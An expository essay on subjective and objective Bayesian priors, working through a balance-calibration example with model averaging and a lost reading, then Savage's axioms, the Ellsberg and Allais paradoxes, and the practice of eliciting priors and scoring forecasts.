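# Subjective and Objective Bayesian Priors over Models and Missing Variables

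## Priors, models and missing values as parts of one joint distribution

Bayesian statistics uses probability to describe uncertainty about anything unknown, such as a physical constant, a measurement not yet taken, a missing value in a dataset, or the choice between rival theories. It rests on a theorem by Thomas Bayes, published in 1763, two years after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace later applied the theorem across the sciences and used uniform distributions to represent ignorance (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, *The Bayesian Way*, 2025).

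Every Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of an unknown before the data come in. Statisticians in the subjective tradition use the prior to record a particular person's beliefs, while those in the objective tradition derive it from a formal rule, so that two analysts with the same problem and the same rule obtain the same prior. The choice of prior matters more when the analyst is also unsure which model is right. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that the probabilities of models are typically quite sensitive to the prior, much more so than estimates within any one model, and that a larger sample does not remove this sensitivity.

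### One unknown number

Suppose a laboratory checks a balance by weighing a reference weight whose mass is known exactly. The balance may have a constant bias, θ, and each reading also has a normally distributed random error with variance 1 mg². Four readings exceed the true mass by 0.2, 1.4, 0.7 and 1.7 mg, an average of 1.0 mg. The laboratory wants to estimate θ.

Write y for the readings and p(a | b) for the probability, or probability density, of a given b. Bayes' theorem is

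p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

On the right, p(θ) is the prior, and p(y | θ), taken as a function of θ with the readings held fixed, is the likelihood. The likelihood is large for values of θ that make the readings probable. The left side is the posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities for θ given the readings.

Let the prior for the bias be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so that a bias beyond 2 milligrams either way is improbable. Sosa and colleagues work through this model in general. With a normal prior of mean μ and variance τ², and n readings whose average is ȳ, the posterior is again normal, with

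mean = (μ/τ² + nȳ) / (1/τ² + n) and variance = 1 / (1/τ² + n).

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the data mean, each weighted by its precision (one over its variance). For the balance, the prior has precision 1 and the four readings together have precision 4, so the posterior mean is (0 + 4 × 1.0)/5 = 0.8 and the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2. This prior has the same effect as one extra reading of zero.

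The denominator of Bayes' theorem looks like a mere scaling constant, but it matters a good deal in what follows. It is

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ,

the likelihood averaged over the prior. Before anyone has taken a reading, this formula gives a probability density to every data set that might turn up, and in that role it is the prior predictive distribution. For a single reading of the balance it is normal with mean 0 and variance 2: one unit of variance from the random error, one from the uncertainty about the bias. Once the data are in, the value of p(y) at the data observed is a single number, the marginal likelihood.

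Forecasts made after the data use the same averaging, with the posterior in place of the prior. If z is a reading nobody has seen, its posterior predictive distribution is

p(z | y) = ∫ p(z | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

Here that is normal with mean 0.8 and variance 1.2.

### Adding models and unseen values

The laboratory may also suspect that the balance has no bias at all. That gives two models. Under M₀ the bias is exactly zero, and under M₁ it is unknown, with the normal prior above. Suppose too that the technician took a fifth reading and lost the slip of paper. The unknowns are now of three different sorts: a model, a parameter and a missing value. A Bayesian treats them all alike, by writing one distribution for everything, seen and unseen:

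p(M, θ, y, z) = p(M) × p(θ | M) × p(y, z | θ, M).

The joint distribution is the product of the probability of the model, the prior on its parameters given the model, and the distribution of all the data, observed and missing, given both. *Model Uncertainty* (Clyde and George, 2004) describes this product as a three-stage random process that draws a model, then parameter values from that model's prior, then the data. The analyst sees only part of the data and infers the missing values, the parameters and the model from it.

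Reasoning backwards always follows the same recipe. Fix y at the values observed, sum or integrate over whatever is not of interest, and rescale what remains so that it totals 1. The result is a conditional distribution of the joint distribution. Applied to θ within one model, the recipe gives back Bayes' theorem as above. Applied to the models, it gives

p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ),

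where p(y | Mₖ) is the marginal likelihood of model k. Applied to the lost reading, it gives

p(z | y) = Σₖ p(z | y, Mₖ) p(Mₖ | y),

which is each model's posterior predictive distribution, weighted by that model's posterior probability. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging, and usually have in mind a future observation. The formula makes no distinction between a reading that nobody has taken yet and one that somebody took and lost.

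Comparing two models requires only the ratio of their probabilities, their odds. Dividing the formula for one model by the formula for the other leaves

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds,

where the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace the method to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist whose rules for priors founded much of the objective tradition. The Bayes factor does not depend on the prior odds, so two people who disagree about how plausible a bias was to begin with can still agree on how far the readings should move them. They must, however, agree on the prior for θ inside M₁, because the marginal likelihood is an average over that prior.

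Missing values complicate the last factor of the product. In a regression, the gaps are often in the explanatory variables, which then need a distribution of their own. *Model Uncertainty and Missing Data* (García-Donato, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) splits the factor into three pieces: the outcome given the explanatory variables, the explanatory variables themselves, and the pattern of gaps given all the values. Only the first piece differs between the paper's models. Clyde (2025), in *Invited Discussion of "Model Uncertainty and Missing Data"*, explains that a model's marginal likelihood is then the marginal likelihood of the outcome computed as if the data were complete, averaged over the plausible ways of filling the gaps.

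The joint distribution needs a term for the pattern of gaps because a gap can itself be evidence. If the balance fails to print any reading above 2 milligrams, a blank slip suggests a large value. García-Donato and colleagues prove that the term drops out of the comparison of models if the values are missing at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on observed values, and the prior treats the parameters that govern the gaps as independent of all the others. A slip lost on the way back to the office meets the first condition, but a balance that fails to print high readings does not, because the chance of a gap then depends on the missing value.

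### Two models and four readings

The two models of the balance each have prior probability one half. Under M₀, the density of the four readings is 0.00172, the product of four standard normal densities. Under M₁, it is 0.00381, averaged over the possible biases. The Bayes factor in favour of a bias is therefore 2.2, and since the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are also 2.2. The posterior probability of M₁ is 2.2/3.2, or 0.69, and that of M₀ is 0.31.

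A Bayes factor of 2.2 is weak evidence. On the scale that Kass and Raftery adapted from Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", and strong evidence begins at 20. They also interpret the Bayes factor as a comparison of how well the two models forecast the data. A model's marginal likelihood is the density it gives to the first reading, times the density it gives to the second once the first is known, and so on through the data. For the balance, the ratios of these densities, M₁ over M₀, are 0.71, 1.24, 1.09 and 2.29, and their product is 2.2. The first reading, 0.2, is slight evidence against a bias, and most of the evidence for one comes from the last reading, 1.7. This interpretation does not require either model to be true.

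García-Donato and colleagues explicitly assume that one of the models on the list is the true one. Without such an assumption, the posterior probabilities are harder to interpret. If the real balance drifts over the day, neither M₀ nor M₁ is right, and 0.69 is the probability of M₁ only under the assumption that one of them is.

The lost fifth reading is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under M₀, and normal with mean 0.8 and variance 1.2 under M₁. Averaging over the models gives a mixture of these two distributions, with weights 0.31 and 0.69 and mean 0.69 × 0.8 = 0.55. The probability that the lost reading exceeded 2 milligrams is 2.3 per cent under M₀, 13.7 per cent under M₁, and about 10 per cent under the mixture.

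Researchers often pick the likelier model and ignore the other. Hinne, Gronau and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging*, illustrate the risk with a traveller waiting for a late train. The cause is a slow freight train with probability 0.60, a hailstorm with probability 0.25 and a serious accident with probability 0.15, so a traveller who plans only for the freight train has a 0.40 chance of planning for the wrong thing. Averaging over the models instead can also mislead, as Hinne and colleagues point out. If one model estimates a probability near 0 and another estimates it near 1, the average may be near 0.5, which neither model considers likely. In that case it is better to report the whole mixture than its mean. Averaging also doesn't make up for a poor prior. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), it is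 optimal when the prior is correct, meaning that it performs best on average over many cases whose models and parameters arise with the frequencies the prior assigns.

The missing values and the models also depend closely on each other. The probability of a bias would have become 0.61 if the lost reading had been 0, and 0.89 if it had been 2. Averaged over all the values the reading might have had, the probability is 0.69, the same as from the four surviving readings, because both calculations start from the same joint distribution. But the average is correct only if the possible values follow the mixture over both models, and the weights in that mixture are the probabilities the analyst wants to find.

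### Where the factors come from

*The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) describes two ways to choose p(M) and p(θ | M). The first is elicitation, which turns a person's judgements into a probability distribution. It rests on the work of Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who treated probability as a personal degree of belief; Savage derived such probabilities from a person's consistent preferences among acts. A metrologist who has serviced many balances of this make might arrive at a normal distribution with variance 1 this way. The second way is to apply a formal rule to the model, without using anyone's beliefs as an input. Authors call the result an objective, default, conventional or reference prior, though "rule-based prior" is the plainest name. One analysis can use both, for example a rule for the parameters and a person's judgement for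 the models.

Rules often produce a kind of prior that a person's beliefs about a balance would not. A prior is proper if its total mass, ∫ p(θ) dθ, is 1 or can be scaled to 1. It is improper if

∫ p(θ) dθ = ∞,

in which case no scaling will help. For a parameter that can be any real number, Jeffreys took the density to be constant, p(θ) = c. The area under a constant over an endless line is infinite, however small c is. Kass and Wasserman note that Jeffreys did not consider this a fundamental difficulty.

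The constant c in the prior p(θ) = c does not affect the estimate of the balance's bias, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. The posterior is normal with variance 0.25 and mean 1.0, the average of the readings. This works only if the likelihood multiplied by the prior has a finite integral, even though the prior alone does not (Martino and Llorente, 2026, *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*).

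One factor of the joint distribution now has infinite mass, so the whole product does too, and it is no longer a probability distribution from which the others can be derived by conditioning. The posterior for the bias is still well defined, but the forecast of the first reading and the odds between a bias and no bias may not be. The distribution of the lost reading may not be either, because it depends on those odds. Subjective and objective Bayesians both need to ask how much an analyst loses by using such a prior and how much can be recovered, since a prior that nobody believes may still be convenient.

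## How Savage derives probability from preferences

An infinite total mass counts against a prior only if a person's uncertainty should add up to 1. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) gives a reason why it should. Savage derives probabilities from a person's choices instead of assuming that people have them. He proves that anyone whose preferences meet seven consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with one utility function and one probability distribution whose total mass is 1.

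Savage's result combines two earlier lines of work. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently defined a person's probability by the bets that person would accept. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the idea with a game. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and Patrick then decides whether John must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If John thinks the event has probability 0.25, any price other than $25 exposes him to a bad deal. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that a set of such prices protects John against a sure loss if and only if the prices obey the ordinary rules for adding probabilities. Their argument treats every dollar as worth the same, which is reasonable only for small stakes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived a scale of value, called utility, from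 preferences among lotteries, whereas Savage derived probabilities and utilities together.

### States, consequences and acts

Savage's own introductory example is an omelet. Five good eggs are in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can do three things with it:

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
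| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

The table's columns are states. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. The cells are consequences, meaning anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so each row is an act. The theory covers every such function, including acts that no cook could perform, such as one that yields a six-egg omelet only if the egg is rotten.

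The last ingredient is a preference ordering over the acts. Roughly, a person prefers f to g if they would choose f when f and g were the only options. Savage wanted to determine people's preferences from their decisions rather than from their answers to introspective questions.

### The seven axioms

P1 requires that the person can compare any two acts and that the comparisons are transitive. If the person does not prefer f to g and does not prefer g to h, they do not prefer f to h. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, but guessed that this would be unproductive.

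P2 is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate were going to win the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat were, and therefore buys it without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee point out that this story has only two acts in it, whereas the formal axiom has four, and that the story really illustrates dominance (an act that is better in every case is better overall). They illustrate P2 itself with bets on a race between three horses:

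| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If C wins, f and g pay the same amount, and so do f′ and g′. If A or B wins, f′ pays what f pays, and g′ pays what g pays. By P2, the payoffs if C wins cannot affect either choice, so someone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′.

P3 is the condition that learning an event never changes which of two consequences a person prefers. Someone may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket and change their mind on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage argues that this does not violate P3, because owning a bathing suit is an act, not a consequence. The consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach holding a new racket while the others swim, and news about the picnic does not change which of those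 is better.

Under P4, the event on which a person would rather stake a prize does not depend on the size of the prize. P5 excludes only the person who is indifferent to everything. P6 requires that the states can be divided finely enough. If the person prefers act h to act g, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that replacing the outcome of either act on any one of them with any consequence would not change the preference. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many consequences. If every consequence of g is at least as good as the act f as a whole, the person does not prefer f to g, and if every consequence of g is at most as good as f, the person does not prefer g to f.

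Savage offered these postulates as norms, comparable to the rules of logic, rather than as a description of how people behave. Their main use, in his words, is "to police my own decisions for consistency". He could not refute someone who simply preferred to violate them. He could only report that noticing a circular preference of one's own is uncomfortable in much the same way as noticing a contradiction.

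### From bets to numbers

The proof first defines "more probable than" through a bet. A person has a brown egg and a white egg, and is offered a dollar for correctly naming one that is good, with a promise that both will be exchanged for eggs of guaranteed quality in any case. If the person names the brown egg, they consider it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. P4 ensures that the choice doesn't depend on which prize is offered. P2 ensures that the choice doesn't change if a consolation prize is added for some third event that excludes the other two. The resulting relation between events is therefore a complete ordering that places the certain event above the impossible one, and adding the same event, disjoint from both, to each side preserves the order.

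P6 makes it possible to derive numerical probabilities from the ordering. Consider the event that the lost fifth reading of the laboratory's balance exceeded 2 milligrams. Suppose the person compares a bet on this event with a bet that six tosses of a coin they regard as fair will produce one of a named list of sequences. There are 64 possible sequences. If the person would rather bet on the event than on any list of six sequences, but would rather bet on a list of seven than on the event, their probability for the event lies between 6/64 and 7/64, or 0.094 and 0.109. With ten tosses there are 1,024 sequences, and if the person's preference switches between 103 and 104 of them, the probability lies between 0.1006 and 0.1016. More tosses can make this range as narrow as we like.

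The coin need not be exactly fair. Savage needs only "almost uniform" partitions, in which no r pieces together are more probable than any r + 1 pieces, and proves from P6 that there is one with n pieces for every n. If k is the largest number of pieces that are together no more probable than the event B, then

P(B) = the limit of k/n as n grows.

For the certain event, k always equals n, so its probability is 1. No event can have a larger probability, because k can never exceed n.

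Having derived probabilities, Savage shows that a person must be indifferent between two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities, whichever events produce them. Each act with finitely many consequences can therefore be treated as a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method applies. The best consequence is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of any consequence in between is the one probability u at which the person is indifferent between having it for certain and having the best with probability u and the worst otherwise. Replacing every consequence by its equivalent lottery turns the act into a single lottery between the best and the worst, in which the probability of the best is the act's expected utility. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences.

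In the omelet problem, let the six-egg omelet have utility 1 and the ruined one 0. Suppose that having to wash a saucer lowers utility by 0.05, that a five-egg omelet has utility 0.8, and that wasting a good egg lowers this to 0.7. If the egg is rotten with probability r, breaking it into the bowl has expected utility 1 − r, breaking it into a saucer first has 0.95 − 0.2r, and throwing it away has 0.7 + 0.1r. The saucer is best when r lies between 1/16 and 5/6, so an onlooker who knew the cook's utilities and saw the cook choose the saucer could infer that the cook's probability is in that range.

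### What the theorem gives, and what follows for priors

Stated in full, the result is this. If a person's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there are a probability P over events, with total mass 1, and a utility U over consequences such that

the person does not prefer f to g if and only if E[U(f)] ≤ E[U(g)],

where E is the average under P. There is only one such P. The utility is unique up to scale and origin: aU + b, with a positive, does as well as U, just as Fahrenheit does as well as Celsius. Savage and Peter Fishburn later found, to Savage's surprise, that the axioms also force the utility to be bounded.

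Conditional probability follows from the same seven axioms. If a person does not treat an event D as virtually impossible, their preferences between acts that differ only if D happens also satisfy the axioms. Each event B therefore has a unique probability given D, equal to P(B and D)/P(D). Bayes' theorem follows, and it implies that an event with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the evidence.

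Savage's P need only be finitely additive, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Most mathematicians also assume this for infinite sequences of such events, a property called countable additivity. Savage did not make that an axiom because he knew of no argument that a person who violated it would be unreasonable. A distribution that is only finitely additive can be uniform over the positive integers, giving each integer probability 0, the even numbers probability 1/2, and all the positive integers together probability 1. Some statisticians interpret flat priors this way, but such a distribution is different from a density with infinite mass.

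The theorem applies to the joint distribution of models, parameters, data and missing values. Suppose each state specifies whether the balance has a bias, how large it is, what the four surviving readings are and what was on the lost slip. Then "the balance has a bias" and "the lost reading exceeded 2 milligrams" are events, and a person who satisfies the axioms has a probability for each. The prior over the models, the prior over θ within a model and the distribution of the missing value are marginal or conditional distributions of a single P, so each must have total mass 1.

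A flat density over the whole line cannot be the probability that Savage derives from preferences. Consider two bets, one that pays a prize if the bias is above 0 and another that pays the same prize if it is above 1 milligram. By the axioms, anyone who gives positive probability to a bias between 0 and 1 milligram must prefer the first bet. But before any data come in, the flat density gives both bets the same value, infinity.

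The theorem also matters for the hypothesis that the bias is exactly zero. A continuous prior over θ gives that point probability zero, and no number of readings can raise it. A person who takes the hypothesis seriously has to give it a positive probability of its own, as the two-model comparison does.

The theorem does not determine which P a person should hold. Savage describes someone who considers all 32 outcomes of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks four or more heads in the five tosses more probable than heads on the first two. The first opinion gives these events probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32, so it contradicts the second. The theory reveals this conflict but does not determine which opinion to give up. Most people would keep the 32 equal outcomes because they feel surer of them, and Savage regretted having no way to express "surer" within the theory. Probabilities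 of probabilities do not help, because averaging over them yields a single ordinary probability.

### Personal and necessary probability

Savage saw this openness as a feature of reasonable opinion, not a defect of the theory. On the personal view, which he shared with de Finetti, probability measures one individual's confidence, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. On the "necessary" view, probability measures how far the evidence confirms a proposition as a matter of logic, so only one opinion is correct given the evidence. John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap tried to develop the necessary view, and Jeffreys at first held a similar one. Savage contrasted both views with "objectivistic" views, which tie probability to repeatable events such as coin tosses. Under objectivistic views, a one-off proposition like "this balance is biased" has no useful probability, so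 there can be no prior over models.

A necessary view needs a rule for assigning probabilities without evidence, and the traditional rule gives equal probabilities to possibilities that nothing distinguishes. Savage's counterexample is an urn that holds two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. If those three cases are equally probable, the probability of one of each is 1/3. If the four ways of colouring a first and a second ball are equally probable instead, it is 1/2. The same ambiguity arises with regression models. Two optional explanatory variables give four possible models. If the models are equally probable, the probability that exactly one variable belongs is 1/2, but if the possible numbers of variables are equally probable, it is 1/3.

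A necessary view would be the personal view with enough extra criteria to leave no freedom in choosing probabilities. Savage would have welcomed any convincing new criterion and did not claim to have shown that a necessary view is impossible, but doubted that enough criteria would be found.

Science can rest on differing opinions partly because evidence brings them together. Savage proves that someone who gives positive probability to each of several hypotheses, and expects to see many independent observations whose distribution differs from one hypothesis to the next, must be nearly certain in advance that they will end up nearly certain of the true one. Two people can still disagree at any particular moment. Suppose one person gives a bias in the balance probability 1/2 beforehand and another gives it 1/10. The Bayes factor of 2.2 raises these probabilities to 0.69 and 0.20. If the two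 people share the same prior for the size of the bias, the first person's odds stay nine times the second's however many readings they take, although with enough readings both probabilities will be close to 0 or both close to 1. Savage also conceded that any observational programme fixed in advance will fail to bring together some opinions that are not obviously extreme.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known objections are to P2. Maurice Allais, a French economist, put one of them to Savage at a meeting in Paris in 1952. Most people would take $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 over an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Savage had the same two preferences, then imagined the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets.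 In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option is taken, and tickets 1 to 11 offer the same options in both choices. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $500,000 to prefer the 11 per cent chance of $500,000 as well. Savage reversed his second preference and wrote that he had corrected an error.

Daniel Ellsberg, a decision theorist at the RAND Corporation, published a harder case in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Red, black and yellow correspond to A, B and C in the horse race, and the two preferences violate P2. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.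 People prefer the bets they choose because they know the chances of winning them, 1/3 and 2/3, and do not know the chances for the bets they reject.

Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, traces the reaction to Ellsberg's paradox through Savage's letters. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician, defended the axioms in print. He reported that people who broke them at first often came to follow them once they saw the problem rearranged, and concluded that people need teaching. William Fellner, an economist at Yale, found in experiments that many very intelligent people kept their preferences after hearing both sides. Savage published almost nothing on the paradox. Ellsberg had written that Savage was among those who broke the axioms deliberately, and Zappia finds no denial of this even in private. Savage wrote to de Finetti that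 there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's argument. He told Fellner that the assumptions of his own book were unsatisfactory in certain ways but still almost the best available, and promised to stay open to a better system if one appeared.

Savage wrote in his book that a person who keeps such a pair of preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. By that standard, Raiffa's subjects support the axiom because they changed their minds, while Fellner's subjects, who did not, are evidence against it as a rule binding on everyone. Savage asked Fellner for a worked-out system of axioms as an alternative, but none existed in the early 1960s. David Schmeidler supplied one in 1989, in which degrees of belief need not add up as probabilities do.

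Cedric Smith, a statistician at University College London, had by then proposed a milder repair. Someone who will bet at 2 to 1 on sun against rain, and at 1 to 4 on rain against sun, regards sun as between two and four times as probable as rain, and need not be more exact. Zappia notes that such a person can decline the bets in between without risking a sure loss. In the balance example, a person who can say only that the probability of a bias is between 1/10 and 1/2 ends up, after the four readings, with a probability between 0.20 and 0.69. This range honestly reflects weak knowledge, but it is not very useful. Smith's approach also does not justify improper priors, because every distribution in the range has total mass 1.

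### Small worlds and the value of prizes

Taken literally, Savage's theory applies to a single decision about how to live one's whole life, given everything that might happen. Nobody can make that decision, so people isolate smaller problems, which Savage called small worlds. The consequences in a small world are not final. For example, a new car may count as a simple prize in a small world, but owning it leads to an uncertain mix of holidays, repairs and breakdowns. Savage found that the probabilities derived in a small world may differ from those the same person would have in the full world, even when the small world satisfies all seven axioms.

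Suppose the laboratory's manager thinks it 1/3 probable that the balance is biased. If it is, the laboratory will be short of money, and any cash prize will be worth twice as much as it would be otherwise. A prize paid only if the balance is biased then has expected value 1/3 × 2, and the same prize paid only if it is not has expected value 2/3 × 1. These are equal, so the manager is indifferent between the two bets, and an observer who applies the theorem will report that the manager's probability of bias is 1/2. In Savage's formula, the small-world probability of an event is its true probability multiplied by the ratio of the prize's value in that event to its average value.

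This problem, called state-dependent utility, limits the claim that the probability is unique. If the value of a consequence may vary with the state, then many different pairs of probability and utility lead to the same choices. For example, doubling a state's probability relative to the others and halving the utilities there leaves every comparison unchanged. P3 and P4 do not exclude this, as the manager's case shows. Savage gets a unique probability by further assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state. He defends this assumption, as with the bathing suit, by describing consequences so completely that it becomes true. But the theory also needs acts that yield the same consequence in every state, and it is hard to see how an act could yield a refreshing swim in the state where the picnic is on a mountain.

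Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he had no usable test for this danger and called that a reason for caution. Some cases are clearly safe. For example, the numbers drawn in a lottery don't affect what a car is worth to an ordinary person. Most scientific hypotheses likewise don't affect what things are worth to most people, so the objection is weaker for a prior on a physical constant than for a prior on next year's unemployment.

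### Betting on a model

A bet can be settled only if someone can establish the outcome, and nobody will ever establish that the bias of a balance is exactly zero. If nobody can bet on whether a model is true, it is unclear what a probability for it could mean on Savage's account.

De Finetti had an answer for the simplest models, and Savage adopted it. Consider a long series of tosses of one coin, and a person for whom the probability of any pattern of results depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, and not on their order. De Finetti proved that such a person's probability for a particular pattern with y heads in n tosses must have the form

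∫ pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ dM(p),

where M is a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and is essentially unique. The formula looks like a prior M over an unknown chance p. But the person need not believe that the coin has any such hidden property. M summarises opinions about tosses, which anyone can watch, and it also approximates the person's probabilities for the proportion of heads in a very long run.

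A prior over models then affects ordinary bets. Let M put half its mass on p = 1/2, the model on which the coin is fair, and spread the other half evenly from 0 to 1. The probability of ten heads in ten tosses is 0.5 × (1/1,024) + 0.5 × (1/11), or about 0.046. Someone who gives the fair-coin model probability 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly gets about 0.010. Because they disagree about the model, the two would accept different odds on ten heads, and ten tosses would settle the bet.

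The answer works less well when nobody believes any of the models on the list, as is usual when an analyst averages over regressions. In Savage's terms the list then has probability zero, and data cannot change that. The analyst could add "none of these" as a further model, but it would need its own distribution for the data, which the analyst lacks. Analysts usually proceed as if the list were complete. In doing so they choose what Savage called a small world, and he had no general rule for choosing one and relied on judgement and experience.

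## Asking a person for a prior

By Savage's theorem, a consistent person has exactly one probability for every event, but people cannot find these numbers simply by introspection. Savage returned to this difficulty in a 1971 paper, and Sono's Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), quotes its practical section at length. Savage called vagueness "a major obstacle" and observed that people often change their first answers greatly when they reflect on what those answers imply.

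Elicitation is a structured way to turn a person's knowledge into a prior. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes it as work for two people, an expert who knows the subject and an analyst who asks the questions and turns the answers into a distribution. Someone who wants a prior for their own research can take both roles.

### From judgements to a distribution

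The analyst first chooses a quantity that the expert can picture, and defines it so exactly that two experts could not read it differently. In 2014 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan ran a workshop in which five experts judged how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. The group spent the morning on training, a practice elicitation and a dossier of evidence (O'Hagan 2019, *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). The dossier matters because people tend to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily, often recent evidence or their own work.

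Each expert then privately wrote down a lowest and a highest plausible value, a median, and two quartiles. The quantity is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and the quartiles split each half into two equally likely parts. To check the range, the analyst asks the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If the expert would believe the report rather than suspect a mistake, the range should be wider. The analyst then fits a distribution to the median and quartiles, tells the expert what it implies about other events, and revises it with the expert until those implications seem right.

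The order of the questions matters because people's estimates stay too close to the first number they see, an effect called anchoring. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people in ten training courses by asking about the number of Muslims counted in England and Wales in the 2011 census. Everyone gave the probability that it exceeded 8 million and the probability that it exceeded 2 million, but half started with 8 million and half with 2 million. The group that started with 8 million gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. In O'Hagan's procedure, the expert gives their own extremes before the median, so these are the only anchors, and they pull the median in opposite directions.

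Another of O'Hagan's experiments explains why the procedure uses quartiles instead of 95 per cent ranges. Participants imagined driving a taxi to Heathrow, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic. The average answer was about 90 minutes whether O'Hagan first asked for a time they were 95 per cent sure not to exceed or one they were "almost sure" not to exceed. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people do not distinguish well between 95 per cent and near certainty.

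Some analysts instead ask the expert to distribute counters among ranges of values. Experts find this easy, but they tend to spread the counters too evenly. O'Hagan asked two groups how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. One group gave "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077. The other group, which saw that range split into two, gave the two parts a total of 0.104.

### Paying for an honest answer

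An expert may also have a reason to misstate their probability. Savage's 1971 paper is about proper scoring rules, which are payment rules under which a person maximises their average payment only by reporting their real probability.

Suppose a forecaster receives $100 minus a penalty. Let x be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not, and let q be the probability the forecaster reports. The penalty is $100 × (x − q)², the squared error. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected penalty, in units of $100, is

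p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting p minimizes the expected penalty. A penalty of |x − q|, the plain distance, can instead reward exaggeration. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which falls as q rises whenever p is above one half. A forecaster whose real probability is 0.7 expects to lose $42 by reporting 0.7 but only $30 by reporting 1.

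The argument assumes that the forecaster values every dollar equally. Suppose instead that the value of a payment to the forecaster grows as its square root, and that the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.9. Under the squared-error rule, the best report is then about 0.83, because the lower figure protects against a very small payment if the day is dry. Large payments make people think harder but also increase this distortion, so Savage hoped small or purely symbolic payments would be enough.

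A scoring rule also needs an observed outcome. Savage's example is a geologist who advises an oil company on where to drill. If the geologist is pessimistic, the company may not drill, and then nobody learns whether the geologist was right. Savage suggested giving the geologist a share of the company's profits and losses, which rewards honest advice as long as the company acts on it. A prior on a parameter has the same problem as a bet on a model, because nobody observes the parameter.

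### Asking about data instead of parameters

Mikkola and colleagues point out that many parameters, especially in the social sciences, have no meaning outside their model. An expert may have no opinion about such parameters but still know what the data are likely to look like. The software paper *elicito* (2025) calls questions about parameters structural elicitation and questions about outcomes predictive elicitation. Joseph Kadane and colleagues published a predictive method for linear regression in 1980. According to *Re-examining informative prior elicitation*, they asked experts for quantiles of the predicted outcomes and worked back to a prior on the coefficients.

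The simplest case has one unknown mean. An expert says that the next reading of some instrument has median 10, and that its middle half runs from 8 to 12. The instrument's measurement error is normal with variance 4. If the expert's distribution for the reading is normal too, its quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the median, so

standard deviation of the next reading = 2/0.674 = 2.97, and variance = 8.8.

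A reading is the true mean plus an independent error, so its variance is the sum of their variances. The variance of the true mean is therefore 8.8 − 4 = 4.8. The prior on the true mean is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation √4.8, or about 2.2.

The analyst can now show the expert consequences of the prior that the expert never stated. If the first reading turned out to be 14, the expert should expect the next to be about 10 + (4.8/8.8) × 4 = 12.2. An expert who would expect only 11 has given answers inconsistent with the measurement variance, and one of the figures has to change. The prior also implies a 5 per cent chance that the first reading exceeds 14.9, but that figure depends on the normal shape. A Cauchy distribution with the same median and quartiles has much heavier tails and gives a chance of 12 per cent.

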